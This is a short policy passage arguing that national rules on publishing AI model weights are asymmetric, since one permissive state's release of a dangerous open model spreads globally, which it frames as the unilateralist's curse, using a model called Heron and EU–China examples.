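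Letting countries try different rules works well when the effects stay mostly at home. A government that lets its hospitals buy a bad model harms its own patients, but it can cancel the contracts, and other countries learn to avoid the mistake. If it allows a dangerous model to be published, however, people everywhere are affected, and changing the law later cannot undo the harm. Chilukuri's colleagues at CNAS warn that some judgments about dangerous abilities may be wrong, and that a dangerous open model allowed by a poorly set threshold will spread around the world.

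When national rules differ, other states can make up for one state's excessive caution but not for its excessive permission. If several states could each permit the same harmful release, the model becomes public even if only the most optimistic one misjudges the risk, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If one state is too cautious, a developer elsewhere can publish a similar model.

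If one country allows a model's weights to be published, people everywhere can get them. For most models this is an advantage, because their release does more good than harm and a foolish ban in one country shouldn't deprive everyone else. It is a serious problem for the few models that could cause severe and lasting damage. The EU and China can disagree indefinitely about which models a hospital may buy, but if either allows Heron to be published, its weights will be available in both.
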